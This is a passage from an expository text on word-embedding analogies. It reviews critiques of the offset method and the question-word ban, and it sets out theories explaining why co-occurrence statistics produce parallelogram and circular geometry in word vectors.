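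snow - ice + rock = (0, 0.4, -0.4) + (-1, -1, 1) = (-1, -0.6, 0.6)

This target has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with rock and -0.09 with powder. The arithmetic has barely moved it away from rock, so the result is that ice is to snow as rock is to rock. The rule then excludes ice, snow and rock, which leaves powder as the only possible answer. With a full vocabulary, the answer would more likely be stone or rocks.

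Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, found that real vectors behave much like this. When he ran the Google questions on word2vec vectors without the ban, the nearest word to b - a + c was c itself in 93% of cases and b in another 5%. On most questions, then, the offset was too small to move the prediction away from c.

Linzen then asked how well a program could do with the ban but without the offset. One of his baselines ignores a and b completely and returns the nearest neighbour of c. Another ignores only a, and returns the word nearest to b + c. He compared them on three sets of word2vec vectors, which differed in the size of the context window:

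| words on each side | offset method | nearest to b + c | nearest to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 53% | 12% | 11% |
| **5** | 60% | 31% | 24% |
| **10** | 58% | 32% | 25% |

A program that does not use *a* gets more than half of the offset method's score with a window of ten words, but less than a quarter with a window of two. The vectors with the lowest score therefore gave the strongest evidence of consistent offsets, which is a good reason not to compare vectors by analogy scores alone.

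The categories differ even more. On plurals, the nearest neighbour of c was the right answer 70% of the time, because the word closest to banana tends to be bananas. Linzen got 45% of the plurals right even when he subtracted the offset, which should lead away from the plural. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) point out in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* that the offset method improved on the 70% by only about ten points. A high score on plurals therefore shows mainly that singulars and plurals lie close together.

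Linzen's last check was to reverse the questions, so that "debug is to debugging as scream is to what?" becomes "debugging is to debug as screaming is to what?". Reversing a question only flips the sign of the offset, so if the score depended only on how consistent the offsets are, the direction would not matter. But accuracy fell by 0.11 on average. For common capitals it fell from 0.90 to 0.53, and for American cities and states from 0.69 to 0.17. The drop for cities and states is expected, because Chicago is in only one state but Illinois has many cities. That doesn't explain the drop for capitals, since a country normally has only one. Across the categories, the change in the offset method's score correlated at 0.72 with the change in the score of the baseline that only looks up c's nearest neighbour. The score therefore depends on how crowded the words are around c and around the answer,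 as well as on the offset.

Excluding the words in the question is a reasonable rule for a program that solves analogies. As Linzen says, a person who understood the task would not answer with one of those words either. The rule becomes a problem when people use the program's success as evidence about the layout of the vectors, because some of that success is due to the rule. It also applies to the most famous example. Ethayarajh (2019) states in *Rotate King to get Queen* that the nearest vector to king - man + woman should be queen if one excludes the words in the question.

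More recent work has largely accepted the criticism. The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) lists the tendency to return b or c as a known problem with the method. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) scores vectors with several analogy methods, including two that check only whether the answer is similar to words in the question.

Contessi, Fosci and Psaila (2025), in *Linguistic Analogies in Word Embeddings*, repeated the comparison with new questions. They used word2vec vectors that Google had trained on about 100 billion words of news, cut down to the 300,000 most frequent words, and generated most of their word pairs automatically from dictionaries and lists. They ran every question with and without the ban:

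| relation | example | with the ban | without the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| **capitals** | Norway : Oslo | 78.8% | 28.6% |
| **comparatives** | tall : taller | 81.4% | 11.4% |
| **plural nouns** | chair : chairs | 67.8% | 5.2% |
| **male and female** | actor : actress | 39.3% | 10.4% |
| **opposites** | hot : cold | 12.1% | 2.0% |
| **currencies** | Mexico : peso | 0.8% | 0.1% |

The test matches each pair with itself, as in cats - cat + cat, and the program always gets these questions wrong with the ban and right without it. Among 94 pairs of countries and capitals, they add only about one point to the score without the ban. The test also includes pairs whose male and female forms are identical, such as teacher and teacher, where the ban rules out the right answer.

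Contessi and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that offsets cannot represent analogies and that, with the ban, the method often finds the right word by chance. A random choice among 300,000 words would almost never be right, and for capitals the arithmetic found the exact answer more than a quarter of the time without the ban. The figures do support the narrower conclusion that the offset between a country and its capital is large and consistent enough to lead to the right word fairly often, while the offset between a singular and its plural rarely is.

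### Doctors, nurses and the ban

The ban has also affected a public argument about prejudice in word vectors. The best-known example is in the title of a 2016 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* Analogies like this quickly became a popular way to show that vectors absorb stereotypes from their training text.

*Fair Is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2020) points out a flaw in analogy tests that bar the program from returning a word from the question. Asked "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", the program has to name a word other than "doctor", even though "doctor" is its answer without the ban, and any other word will look like a judgement about women.

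But that answer does not show that the vectors are unbiased, because a program that returns c in 93% of cases would probably return "doctor" whether or not the vectors linked medicine more closely with men. To measure bias, researchers need to compare similarities directly, for example by checking whether "doctor" is closer to "he" than to "she".

### Relations that a single offset misses

The Google questions turned out to cover the easier relations. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) built a broader collection, the Bigger Analogy Test Set, with 40 relations of four types and 50 word pairs for each relation. Drozd and colleagues report that GloVe scored 80.4% on the Google set and 28.5% on this one. Their own word2vec vectors, with the usual offset method, scored as follows:

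| type of relation | examples | correct |
|---|---|---|
| **grammatical endings** | student : students, strong : stronger | 61.0% |
| **facts about the world** | Athens : Greece, blood : red | 26.5% |
| **word formation** | bake : baker, create : recreate | 11.2% |
| **dictionary relations** | sofa : couch, clean : dirty, car : engine | 9.1% |

Rogers and colleagues used the same collection and found that the main thing the successful questions had in common was an answer close to c. For nearly 40% of the questions the method got right, c and the answer were within ten places of each other in the ranking of nearest neighbours. For more than 40% of the questions with low accuracy, they were over 90 places apart. A word such as happiness appears in different kinds of sentence from happy, so the two lie further apart than strong and stronger do.

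This looks like a limit of the method, not only a defect of particular vectors. Snow is related to ice in one way and to white, snowy, blizzard and shovel in others. A model cannot make all of these words snow's nearest neighbours, and it faces the same problem with every other word. Rogers and colleagues argue that an analogy score therefore measures whether a model happens to put close together the kinds of words that the test's makers chose to ask about.

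Distance is not the only obstacle. Rogers and colleagues took one question, "marry is to what?", and tried to get the answer remarry from ten different example pairs, each consisting of a verb and the same verb with re- in front:

| example pair | answer |
|---|---|
| **acquire : reacquire** | fiancée |
| **tell : retell** | betrothed |
| **engage : reengage** | eloped |
| **appear : reappear** | marries |
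| **adjust : readjust** | marrying |
| **apply : reapply** | remarry |

The other four pairs gave marries or marrying, so only one pair in ten gave the right answer. Marry and remarry are the same distance apart in every case, so the failures must come from differences between the example offsets. The margins were small. With tell and retell, betrothed scored 0.51 and remarry 0.49. Rogers and colleagues see no reason to expect better, because even if "again" appears more often around verbs with re-, the increase need not be the same for every verb.

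Levy and Goldberg had noticed similar patterns in the errors. On verb endings, the program was over ten times more likely to pick the right verb in the wrong form than a wrong verb in the right form. On questions about American cities and states, word2vec vectors also gave Fresno as a wrong answer 82 times. Wrong answers that recurred at least ten times within a relation made up 39% of all word2vec errors.

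The ban makes some questions impossible to answer correctly. Rogers and colleagues give the example "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", where the answer, white, is already in the question. A program that correctly answers "blood is to red as snow is to what?" would still have to get the sugar question wrong.

Church (2016), in *Word2Vec*, raised a different worry about the standard test. He found that every word in the Google set appears in at least two different positions in the questions, and that the set uses only 905 words. The third word alone settles the answer 85% of the time. If it is Argentina, for example, the answer can only be Argentinean or peso. Church reached 98.7% by exploiting these patterns. He argued that such an artificial sample is a poor basis for general conclusions about analogies. He was not accusing word2vec of cheating, since it does not see the test questions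 during training.

For comparison, Church took 190 questions from real SATs, the American college admission test, and word2vec did much worse on them. Part of the difference comes from the format. Students saw "audacious" and "boldness" and chose the best match from five pairs, while Church's program was also given "sanctimonious" and had to produce "hypocrisy" without any options to choose from. Few people would think of exactly that word. Church also printed the ten best candidates for "man is to woman as king is to what?". "Queen" came first, but only two of the ten were singular and female.

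### Learning a relation from many pairs

An analogy may fail even when the vectors encode the relation, because a single pair of words can be a poor guide to it. For example, Queen is also the name of a band, so the offset between king and queen reflects rock music as well as gender.

Drozd and colleagues tested this in two ways. The simpler way was to average the offsets of many word pairs, so that the peculiarities of individual words tend to cancel out. With word2vec vectors, this raised the score from 26.5% to 34.6% for facts about the world and from 61.0% to 69.8% for grammatical endings.

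The other way changes the question. Instead of asking what is to France as Tokyo is to Japan, it asks which word belongs with Tokyo, Beijing and other capitals and is also close to France. The steps are:

1. Collect 50 pairs for the relation and set two aside for testing.
2. Train a simple classifier to tell the answer words of the other pairs (the capitals) from the countries and from random words.
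3. For each word in the vocabulary, multiply the classifier's probability that it is a capital by its cosine similarity with France.
4. Return the word with the highest result.

With this method the score rose to 87.2% for grammatical endings, to 43.6% for facts about the world, and from 11.2% to 45.6% for word formation. Dictionary relations improved only from 9.1% to 15.4%. That makes sense, because synonyms such as couch and automobile have no common class that the classifier could learn to tell apart from sofa and car.

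These gains show that the vectors held much more information about the relations than a single offset could extract, so a low score for the offset method partly reflects the method. The comparison is uneven, though, because the classifier uses 48 examples of the relation and the offset method uses one. The classifier also doesn't have to represent the relation between France and Paris. It only has to identify capitals and measure how close each one is to France. Rogers and colleagues found that the classifier method, too, does best when the answer is close to c, but that it works just as well without the ban. Because it doesn't need the ban, it gives better evidence of what the vectors contain.

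Ethayarajh asked whether a relation has to be an offset, which shifts every word by the same amount. A rotation turns all the vectors around the origin, and a general linear map can also stretch them. Ethayarajh took 2,000 random words, added the average offset of a relation to each, and calculated the rotation and the linear map that came closest to producing the same shift. On the Google categories, accuracy was 78.2% with the average offset, 76.1% with rotations and 79.8% with linear maps. For countries and currencies, it was 46.7% with the linear map and 26.7% with the offset. For opposites, it was 62.1% with the rotation and 51.7% with the offset.

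The average gain is under two points. Ethayarajh also tested each relation on the same pairs he had used to calculate its average offset, so all these scores are somewhat inflated. His result still weakens the link between analogy scores and straight, parallel offsets, because a quite different transformation does about as well.

A more direct approach is to measure how similar the offsets are, without searching for the nearest word. *[b] = [d]* (2026) cites earlier work that found this measure more robust. The paper applies the arithmetic to vectors that speech models compute from recordings, and tests whether the sound d minus t plus p gives b. Its main test is still the older nearest-word test, because the direct comparison would have left only 36 of the 236 analogies in one of its two collections.

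### Where people depart from the parallelogram

If snow - ice equals powder - rock, the four words form the corners of a parallelogram. The psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed this as a model of how people complete analogies in 1973, long before word2vec, and it worked well on a small set of animal names. In *Parallelograms revisited*, Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020) tested whether this model describes human judgement with vectors from word2vec and GloVe.

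They first gave people analogies to complete, with about 30 answers to each question. People often disagreed, and in the three sets of questions an average of only 47% to 55% of participants gave the most popular answer. The test sets for word vectors don't capture this disagreement because they count only one answer as correct. A person asked what is to rock as snow is to ice might well say sand, gravel or dust, and none of these is a worse answer than powder. Rogers and colleagues make the same point with "trout is to river as lion is to what?", which could be answered with den, savanna or zoo.

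Peterson and colleagues then ranked the whole vocabulary in two ways, by closeness to the parallelogram's fourth corner and by plain similarity to the third word. When the two rankings placed a human answer differently, similarity placed it higher 54% of the time with word2vec and 57% of the time with GloVe. The parallelogram was slightly better at predicting the most popular answer, but not by a statistically significant margin. Linzen's baseline, which looks only at the neighbours of the third word, therefore describes people's answers fairly well. This does not show that people ignore relations, since participants in a hurry may have just written down a related word.

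To remove that possibility, a second experiment asked people to rate how similar the relations in two pairs were, on a scale from 1 to 7. The offsets predicted these ratings well for some relations, and best for a person and their tool, as in farmer and tractor. For pairs of similar words, such as car and auto, the direction of the offset did not help predict the ratings. This is unsurprising, because words that mean nearly the same thing have a short offset between them, and short offsets need not point the same way. The direction did not help for contrasts such as old and young either.

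The last two experiments apply to any model that compares fixed offsets. The cosine similarity of two offsets is the same in either order, but people's ratings depended on the order. They rated the similarity of "angry : smile" and "exhausted : run" 4.76 when the angry pair came first and 2.36 when the exhausted pair did. When the angry pair comes first, people may think of something one doesn't want to do in that state, such as smiling when angry or running when exhausted. When the exhausted pair comes first, they may think of causes, and running exhausts people but smiling doesn't usually make them angry. Of 500 comparisons, 75 had significantly different ratings in the two orders, while about 25 would be expected by chance.

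Distances also obey the triangle inequality. If one point is close to a second, and the second to a third, the first cannot be very far from the third. Peterson and colleagues wrote twelve sets of three word pairs to test this. One set was nurse and patient, mother and baby, and frog and tadpole. A nurse cares for a patient as a mother cares for a baby, and a baby grows up to be like its mother as a tadpole grows into a frog, but nurse and patient are not related as frog and tadpole are. In nine of the twelve sets, people's ratings clearly broke the inequality.

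The results of both experiments seem to arise because two words can be related in several ways at once, and people choose the relation that suits the comparison. Static vectors for "mother" and "baby" have only one offset between them, which has to represent both caring and growing up. Peterson and colleagues leave open the possibility that a parallelogram rule would work better with vectors that change with the context.

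## Why does the arithmetic work when it does?

In the toy table of PMI values, snow - ice + rock exactly equaled powder because the invented numbers made powder differ from rock by the same factors as snow differs from ice. Nobody arranges real text that way or trains word2vec on analogies. We therefore need to explain why ordinary writing comes close to this pattern, and why the pattern survives when word2vec compresses a huge table into a few hundred numbers per word and gets many of the entries slightly wrong.

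### Equal ratios make a parallelogram

Take a neighbouring word c, such as shovel, and suppose that

P(c | snow) / P(c | ice) = P(c | powder) / P(c | rock)

If shovel is four times as likely near snow as near ice, it is then also four times as likely near powder as near rock. When this ratio condition holds for every neighbouring word, the four PMI rows form an exact parallelogram. The proof takes two lines:

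1. PMI(w, c) = log P(c | w) - log P(c), so subtracting the row for ice from the row for snow cancels log P(c) and leaves log [P(c | snow) / P(c | ice)] in each position. Powder and rock work the same way.
2. The two ratios are equal for every c, so their logarithms are equal too. Hence snow - ice = powder - rock, which rearranges to snow - ice + rock = powder.

The argument also works in reverse, so a parallelogram implies the matching ratios. Pennington and colleagues built GloVe around this link between ratios and parallelograms without proving it. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018) proved it for word2vec's short vectors in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, assuming that the vectors' dot products reproduce the PMI table exactly. Under that assumption, the ratio condition means that the difference between the two offsets has a dot product of 0 with every neighbour vector.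 If the neighbour vectors point in enough different directions, that difference must be zero. The training method seems to matter little. According to *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (2023), any method that pulls co-occurring words together and pushes other words apart is enough to produce the parallel lines.

All this restates the parallelogram as a condition on text, but it doesn't explain why text would meet that condition, and text plainly doesn't meet it exactly. One would expect blizzard to be more likely to appear near snow than near ice, for instance, but there is no reason to expect it to be more likely near powder than near rock.

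### A topic that wanders

Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, tried to derive the geometry from a simple model of how text is produced. The text has a topic, represented by a discourse vector t that drifts slowly. At each step the model produces one word, with a probability proportional to e^(t · v), where v is the word's vector. Words whose vectors point the same way as t come up often, so words with similar vectors, such as snow and sleet, tend to appear in the same stretch of text.

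The model becomes easy to solve if the word vectors point evenly in all directions. Turning e^(t · v) into a probability means dividing it by the sum over the whole vocabulary, and with evenly spread vectors that sum is nearly the same for every topic. Averaging over all topics then gives

PMI(w, w') ≈ v(w) · v(w') / d

where d is how many numbers each vector has. This would explain why short vectors can reproduce a PMI table at all, which Levy and Goldberg's proof leaves open because it assumes that the vectors are long enough to fit every pair.

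The formula is too rough to explain analogies by itself. When Arora and colleagues fitted vectors to PMI values from 3 billion words of Wikipedia, the average error was 17%. Errors that large could easily have produced wrong answers, since the best answer to an analogy typically beats the second best by only a small margin. They argued that the right answers survive because the errors largely cancel. They assumed that the ratio condition holds with some noise, so each of the 68,430 words in their vocabulary supplies one noisy equation about the offset between, say, snow and ice. An offset has only a few hundred unknown numbers, so most of the noise averages out. By their theorem, this multiplies the relative error by √(d/n) for vectors of d numbers and a vocabulary of n words, which is about one fifteenth for vectors of 300 numbers and their vocabulary. The averaging would also explain why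 short vectors often solve analogies better than full rows of counts.

The argument about noise has held up better than the assumption of evenly spread vectors, although the sum over the vocabulary stayed mostly within 10% of its average when Arora and colleagues checked it on 1,000 random topics. Allen and colleagues proved that PMI rows can't be evenly spread. A word that makes some neighbours more likely must make others less likely, so no word can have a positive PMI with every neighbour, and whole regions of the space stay empty. Evenly spread vectors would also make every pattern in the compressed table about equally strong, but in real tables the strengths vary widely. Above all, Arora and colleagues assume the ratio condition from the start, so they explain how a parallelogram survives noise but not where it comes from.

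### How often the words meet each other

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst wanted to do without assumptions about how the vectors are spread out. They looked at how often the words in an analogy occur near each other, using a measure they call co-occurrence shifted PMI:

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log P(x, y)

Under the conditions of the csPMI theorem, the squared distance between two word vectors falls linearly as csPMI rises. The opposite sides of a parallelogram have equal lengths, so the analogy requires csPMI(ice, snow) to equal csPMI(rock, powder), and csPMI(ice, rock) to equal csPMI(snow, powder). The theorem also requires the four vectors to lie in one plane, because a paper parallelogram folded along its diagonal keeps its side lengths but is no longer flat. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, criticised an early version of the theorem for relying on side lengths alone.

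The theorem implies that if csPMI varies a lot among the pairs in a category, their offsets can't all be the same, so the arithmetic should do worse. Across the 14 categories of Google's questions, the correlation between this variation and accuracy was -0.70. Accuracy was highest for capitals of well-known countries, at 95.4%, and lowest for currencies, at 9.2%. A typical pair of country and capital occurred together about 3,400 times in Wikipedia, and a typical pair of country and currency 19 times. Ethayarajh and colleagues say the arithmetic tolerates errors partly because word2vec fits frequent pairs more closely.

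But a correlation over 14 categories can't separate the effects of frequency and variation, since currencies are worst on both. The direct correlation between distance and csPMI was moderate, at 0.50. The proof also requires each word's neighbour vector to be a scaled copy of its word vector. Allen and Hospedales showed that the two kinds of vector can't be equal for the PMI tables that ordinary text produces, and changing the scale doesn't help. Ethayarajh and colleagues call their conditions idealised but argue that the conditions can still have explanatory value.

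### Pairs that stand in for pairs

Allen and Hospedales based their own account on paraphrase. In their sense, king paraphrases the pair {man, royal} if the words found around king are distributed like the words found where man and royal occur together. An analogy requires one pair to paraphrase another. Ice is to snow as rock is to powder if {snow, rock} paraphrases {ice, powder}, meaning that the words found where snow and rock occur together are distributed much like those found where ice and powder do. This is reasonable to expect, since each pair contains something frozen, something loose and something solid.

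They then showed that, for any four words,

powder = snow - ice + rock + paraphrase error + dependence errors

where each word stands for its whole PMI row. For a neighbouring word c, the paraphrase error is log [P(c | ice, powder) / P(c | snow, rock)], which is 0 if the paraphrase is perfect. The dependence errors measure how much more or less often than chance the two words of each pair occur together, both overall and in the presence of c. Snow and rock may keep company in mountaineering reports, for example. This does no harm if ice and powder are associated to a similar degree, because the two errors then cancel.

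The equation is exact for any arrangement of the vectors. It holds even for words that form no analogy, such as ice, Tuesday, trombone and rock, so it explains the arithmetic only to the extent that the errors are small for real analogies.

Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, measured the paraphrase and dependence errors on 100 million characters of Wikipedia. Only 16% of the word pairs that the paraphrase explanation needs, such as king and woman, ever appeared together within the five-word window. The paraphrase error is undefined for the rest. Where they could calculate it, they ranked all 100 million possible pairs of the 10,000 most frequent words by how well each pair paraphrased one side of a real analogy. The other side typically came millions of places down the list. The dependence errors were three to nine times as large as the paraphrase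 errors.

Allen and Hospedales anticipated the problem of missing pairs and assumed a text large enough for every pair to occur. I think this defence fails because Fournier and Dunbar trained word2vec on the same small text with the same window, and its vectors solved analogies about as well as expected. Word2vec can't have learned anything from co-occurrences that were never in the text.

Offsets between word pairs that share a relation are more nearly parallel than chance would make them, but they are still closer to perpendicular than to parallel. A theory that predicts perfect parallelograms therefore also has to explain how real embeddings deviate from them.

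### Words as lists of yes or no

In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues give a reason for the ratio condition itself. They borrow from psychology the idea that people describe a thing by listing its features. Their model represents a word only as a list of yes-or-no attributes, each of which affects co-occurrence separately. If two words agree on an attribute, how often they co-occur is multiplied by one factor, and if they disagree, by a smaller one.

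Frozen and loose-grained will do as the two attributes. Suppose that agreeing on frozen multiplies co-occurrence by 1.6 and disagreeing multiplies it by 0.4, while for loose-grained the factors are 1.2 and 0.8. (These numbers are invented.) Snow and ice agree on frozen and disagree on loose-grained, so they co-occur 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 times as often as chance predicts. The full table is:

| | snow | ice | powder | rock |
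|---|---|---|---|---|
| **snow** | 1.92 | 1.28 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| **ice** | 1.28 | 1.92 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| **powder** | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.92 | 1.28 |
| **rock** | 0.32 | 0.48 | 1.28 | 1.92 |

In the first column, the ratio of snow to ice is 1.92 / 1.28 = 1.5, and the ratio of powder to rock is 0.48 / 0.32 = 1.5. In the second column, both ratios are two thirds. The ratio condition holds in every column because snow and ice have the same value for frozen, so that factor cancels. This leaves only the factor for loose-grained, which is also the ratio of powder to rock.

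Taking logarithms turns the multiplied factors into a sum. Write each attribute as +1 for yes and -1 for no. The product of two words' values is then +1 if they agree and -1 if they disagree, and the PMI of words i and j becomes

PMI(i, j) = constant + γ₁ × frozen(i) × frozen(j) + γ₂ × loose(i) × loose(j)

where γ₁ and γ₂ depend only on the strengths of the two attributes. Each word's row is therefore a weighted sum of its attributes and nothing else. Changing loose-grained from no to yes adds the same row of numbers whether the word is frozen or not. In the example, snow - ice and powder - rock are both (0.58, -0.58, 0.58, -0.58) in base-2 logarithms. If an attribute is lopsided, with far fewer frozen words than unfrozen ones, the formula gains terms that are still linear in the attributes, and the parallelogram stays exact.

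### Why the logarithm matters

The raw ratios in the table don't form a parallelogram. Subtracting the row for ice from the row for snow gives (0.64, -0.64, 0.16, -0.16), while subtracting the row for rock from the row for powder gives (0.16, -0.16, 0.64, -0.64).

The raw table breaks down into four patterns, and the weakest one spoils the analogy. The strongest pattern, with strength 4, is the same for every word. The frozen pattern has strength 2.4 and the loose-grained pattern 0.8. The fourth, with strength 0.48, combines the two attributes and is positive for snow and rock and negative for ice and powder. Vectors that keep only the three strongest patterns give an exact analogy. Adding the fourth makes it inexact, because snow - ice + rock then includes three positive contributions from that pattern, while powder has a negative one.

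Using fewer dimensions can keep every attribute and leave out the combinations only if the attributes are about equally strong. Suppose a vocabulary has three attributes whose strengths, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The combination of the first two has strength 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so vectors with enough dimensions to include the third attribute also include that combination. Taking the logarithm removes the combinations. With eight attributes there are 256 possible words, and nine numbers per word are then enough to rebuild the whole PMI table.

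Results on Wikipedia agree with this. Korchinski and colleagues built vectors of increasing length for a vocabulary of 10,000 words, once from the raw ratios and once from their logarithms, and tested them on Google's analogy questions. They first added 0.01 to each ratio to avoid taking the logarithm of 0. The logarithms did better, and their score levelled off as the vectors grew longer. This supports the model but isn't decisive, because researchers already knew that PMI beat raw ratios, and Korchinski and colleagues set out partly to explain that.

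Real vocabularies also lack words for many combinations of attributes, and co-occurrence counts are noisy. Analogies can still work in the model because a pattern shared across the vocabulary grows in proportion to the number of words, while random noise grows only with its square root. Going from 100 words to 10,000 makes the patterns a hundred times stronger and the noise only ten times stronger. In one simulation with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues removed 85% of the possible words, and with them more than 97% of the co-occurrence table, then added noise to the rest. Analogies still worked very well once the vectors had at least 12 numbers. Arora and colleagues relied on evenly spread vectors for this robustness, but this model does not need them.

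The key assumption is that attributes act separately. They don't for blizzard, which goes with things that are both frozen and loose-grained, so its link with snow is not the product of a link with cold things and a link with loose things. The more neighbours like blizzard a pair of words has, the more its offset differs from the others in its category. Words with several uses, such as powder, also cause trouble. Korchinski and colleagues say their model leaves out both this kind of ambiguity and attributes arranged in hierarchies. They did extend it to words for which an attribute is neither true nor false, as frozen is for Tuesday, and the parallelograms still held with small corrections.

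The vectors for four things described by two yes-or-no features can form a parallelogram even without any text. *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* (2026) proves that this is the only possible shape if both features must be read exactly off the vectors using as few numbers as possible. Trained vectors don't allow an exact reading, so for them the paper relies on an explanation based on co-occurrence.

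### Deleting the evidence

Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, tested whether word2vec learns the relation between king and queen from sentences that mention both. They removed the co-occurrences of a relation's own word pairs from the training text and concluded that these co-occurrences are not the main source of the regularity. Even when no sentence contains both king and queen, both man and woman, or both actor and actress, king - queen + woman still gives man.

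The attribute model predicts this. The vector for snow summarises a row with thousands of entries, and deleting every passage that mentions snow and ice together changes only one of them. The other entries still reflect the contrast between loose and solid, because they record how often snow and ice each occur near words such as shovel, drift, slab and crack. Korchinski and colleagues showed that the disturbance from such deletions grows only with the square root of the vocabulary size, like random noise, while the attribute patterns grow in proportion to the vocabulary size. When they blanked out the pairs in the Wikipedia table, the analogy scores barely fell. Scores fell more for very long vectors, because these had room for the irregularities created by the deletions as well as the original patterns.

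The result counts against treating csPMI as the cause of the parallelogram. csPMI measures how often the two words of a pair occur together, and the deletion removes those co-occurrences. This doesn't refute Ethayarajh and colleagues' theorem, which concerns vectors that fit the co-occurrence table perfectly, but real vectors evidently get their offsets from something else. The experiment also rules out the idea that the program merely stores phrases such as "the king and his queen". Whatever the program has learned about the relation is spread thinly over the whole vocabulary.

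### Months in a circle

Not all the attributes that words describe are yes-or-no. The months, for example, form a cycle in which April follows March and January follows December. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) study how vectors represent such words. They assume that, apart from the effect of word frequency, how often two months co-occur depends only on how far apart they are in the year, so March and April have the same PMI as September and October. This is approximately true on Wikipedia, where the association fades roughly exponentially with distance.

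In a table with this property, each row is the previous row shifted one place along. The patterns in such tables are waves. The strongest goes through one cycle a year and comes in two versions, a cosine and a sine. Each month therefore gets a pair of numbers (cos θ, sin θ), with θ increasing by 30 degrees a month, which puts the twelve months on a circle like the hours on a clock. Weaker waves, with two, three or more cycles a year, add ripples to the circle. Karkada and colleagues found the circle both in word vectors they computed from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and inside Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

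A circle is bad for the offset method. Put January at 30 degrees, so that March is at (0, 1), April at (-0.5, 0.87) and September at (0, -1). To answer "March is to April as September is to what?", the method calculates

April - March + September = (-0.5, -1.13)

The nearest month is August, at (-0.5, -0.87). On the opposite side of the circle, the offset that moves spring forward by a month moves autumn back by one. The relation "next month" is perfectly regular in the text and in the vectors, and a fixed offset still gets it wrong. (Real vectors contain the smaller waves too, so the sum wouldn't land in exactly this place.)

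Years don't repeat, so they form an open curve instead of a loop. Places vary in two directions. For the 48 adjoining US states, Karkada and colleagues assumed that co-occurrence falls off with the distance between the states' centres. This predicted patterns that change slowly across the map, and the vectors from Wikipedia had similar patterns. A simple probe can read a date or a latitude from the vectors because a few slowly changing patterns added together approximate a straight line.

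Karkada and colleagues also set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the level expected by chance, and vectors of 1,000 numbers still put the months in the right order around a circle. The information about their order comes from the many other words associated with a season. Ski, for example, occurs more with December than with August, and beach occurs more with August. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, while number words such as one and seventeen did not help.

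### The text and the world behind it

In all the best-supported explanations, the geometry of the vectors comes from regularities in word co-occurrence counts. In the attribute model, "frozen" is a name for a factor that multiplies co-occurrence, and the proof holds whatever the factor is called and whether the substances are real or imaginary.

Still, something must cause the regularities in how words co-occur. The months co-occur in a cycle presumably because the year is a cycle and people write about skiing in the months when they ski. If *shovel* co-occurs with both *snow* and *powder*, that is because people can shovel both.

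Some features of the geometry reflect the text rather than the world. The curve that Karkada and colleagues found for the years has kinks at the two world wars, and Wikipedia has far more articles about events in 1916 and 1942. May fits the circle of months badly because its static vector also covers the verb in "it may snow", so they left it out when calculating the circle's position. In Gemma, whose vectors are contextual, the circle becomes rounder as the model processes a prompt that makes the month clear.

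The proofs concern only the counts, so they don't show whether a system with such vectors understands anything. Karkada and colleagues write that models trained only on text develop "a form of perceptual grounding", citing language models that arrange hues as a colour wheel. Grounding here means that the arrangement of the vectors matches the arrangement of what people perceive, which doesn't establish whether the vector for red refers to the colour.

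## How much about the physical world do static word vectors hold?

The geometry of word vectors follows from co-occurrence counts, so the vectors can hold a fact about snow or rock only if that fact affects how people write. To find out which facts the vectors hold, researchers estimate a property from them and compare the estimate with something outside the text, such as a map, a laboratory measurement or people's ratings of the things the words name.

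### Hot, cold and the line between them

Cosine similarity gives a single number for each pair of words, and it measures overall likeness well. Günther, Rinaldi and Marelli (2019), in *Vector-space models of semantic representation from a cognitive perspective*, report correlations of about 0.8 with people's ratings of word similarity, which is roughly how well people agree with each other. But a single number can't be used to show that two things are alike in one respect and different in another. For example, dolphins and alligators are similar in size but not in how dangerous they are to us (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2022, *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*).

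Grand and colleagues use a method called semantic projection to compare things in one respect at a time, such as temperature. Subtracting the vector for cold from the vector for hot gives an offset that defines a line from cold to hot. The dot product of any other word's vector with this offset gives that word's position on the line. The table below illustrates this with invented PMI values for four words and three neighbours.

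| | temperature | shiver | burn |
|---|---|---|---|
| **hot** | 3 | -1 | 1 |
| **cold** | 3 | 1 | -1 |
| **snow** | 3 | 2 | -1 |
| **sunshine** | 1 | -1 | 1 |

The offset hot - cold is (0, -2, 2). Its dot product is -6 with snow and 4 with sunshine, so snow lies towards the cold end and sunshine towards the hot end.

The subtraction is necessary because opposites tend to have similar vectors. Hot and cold can both describe coffee, water and weather, and most sentences that contain one still make sense with the other. In the toy table, the two words have a cosine similarity of 0.64 because both are strongly associated with temperature. A program that treats a word's nearest neighbours as its synonyms can therefore reverse the meaning of a sentence.

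The vector for hot is by itself a poor measure of temperature. People mention snow and temperature together so often that its dot product is 6 with snow and 5 with sunshine, which would make snow the hotter of the two. Real vectors have the same problem. When Grand and colleagues used only one end of each scale, the median correlation with people's ratings was 0.06, compared with 0.47 when they used both ends.

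Semantic projection uses the same subtraction as the offset method, but only to put words in order, so it doesn't search a whole vocabulary for the nearest word or need to exclude the question's own words from the possible answers.

### Animals, storms and dragons

Grand and colleagues tested the method with GloVe vectors of 300 numbers each, trained on 42 billion words of web text. They chose nine categories, including animals, weather, cities, sports and mythological creatures, and 17 properties, such as size, danger and temperature. Not every property suits every category, so they tested 52 combinations. For each one, 25 people rated every item on a sliding scale, for example from "small, little or tiny" to "large, big or huge". To draw the matching line in the vector space, the researchers averaged the nine offsets between the three words at one end and the three at the other.

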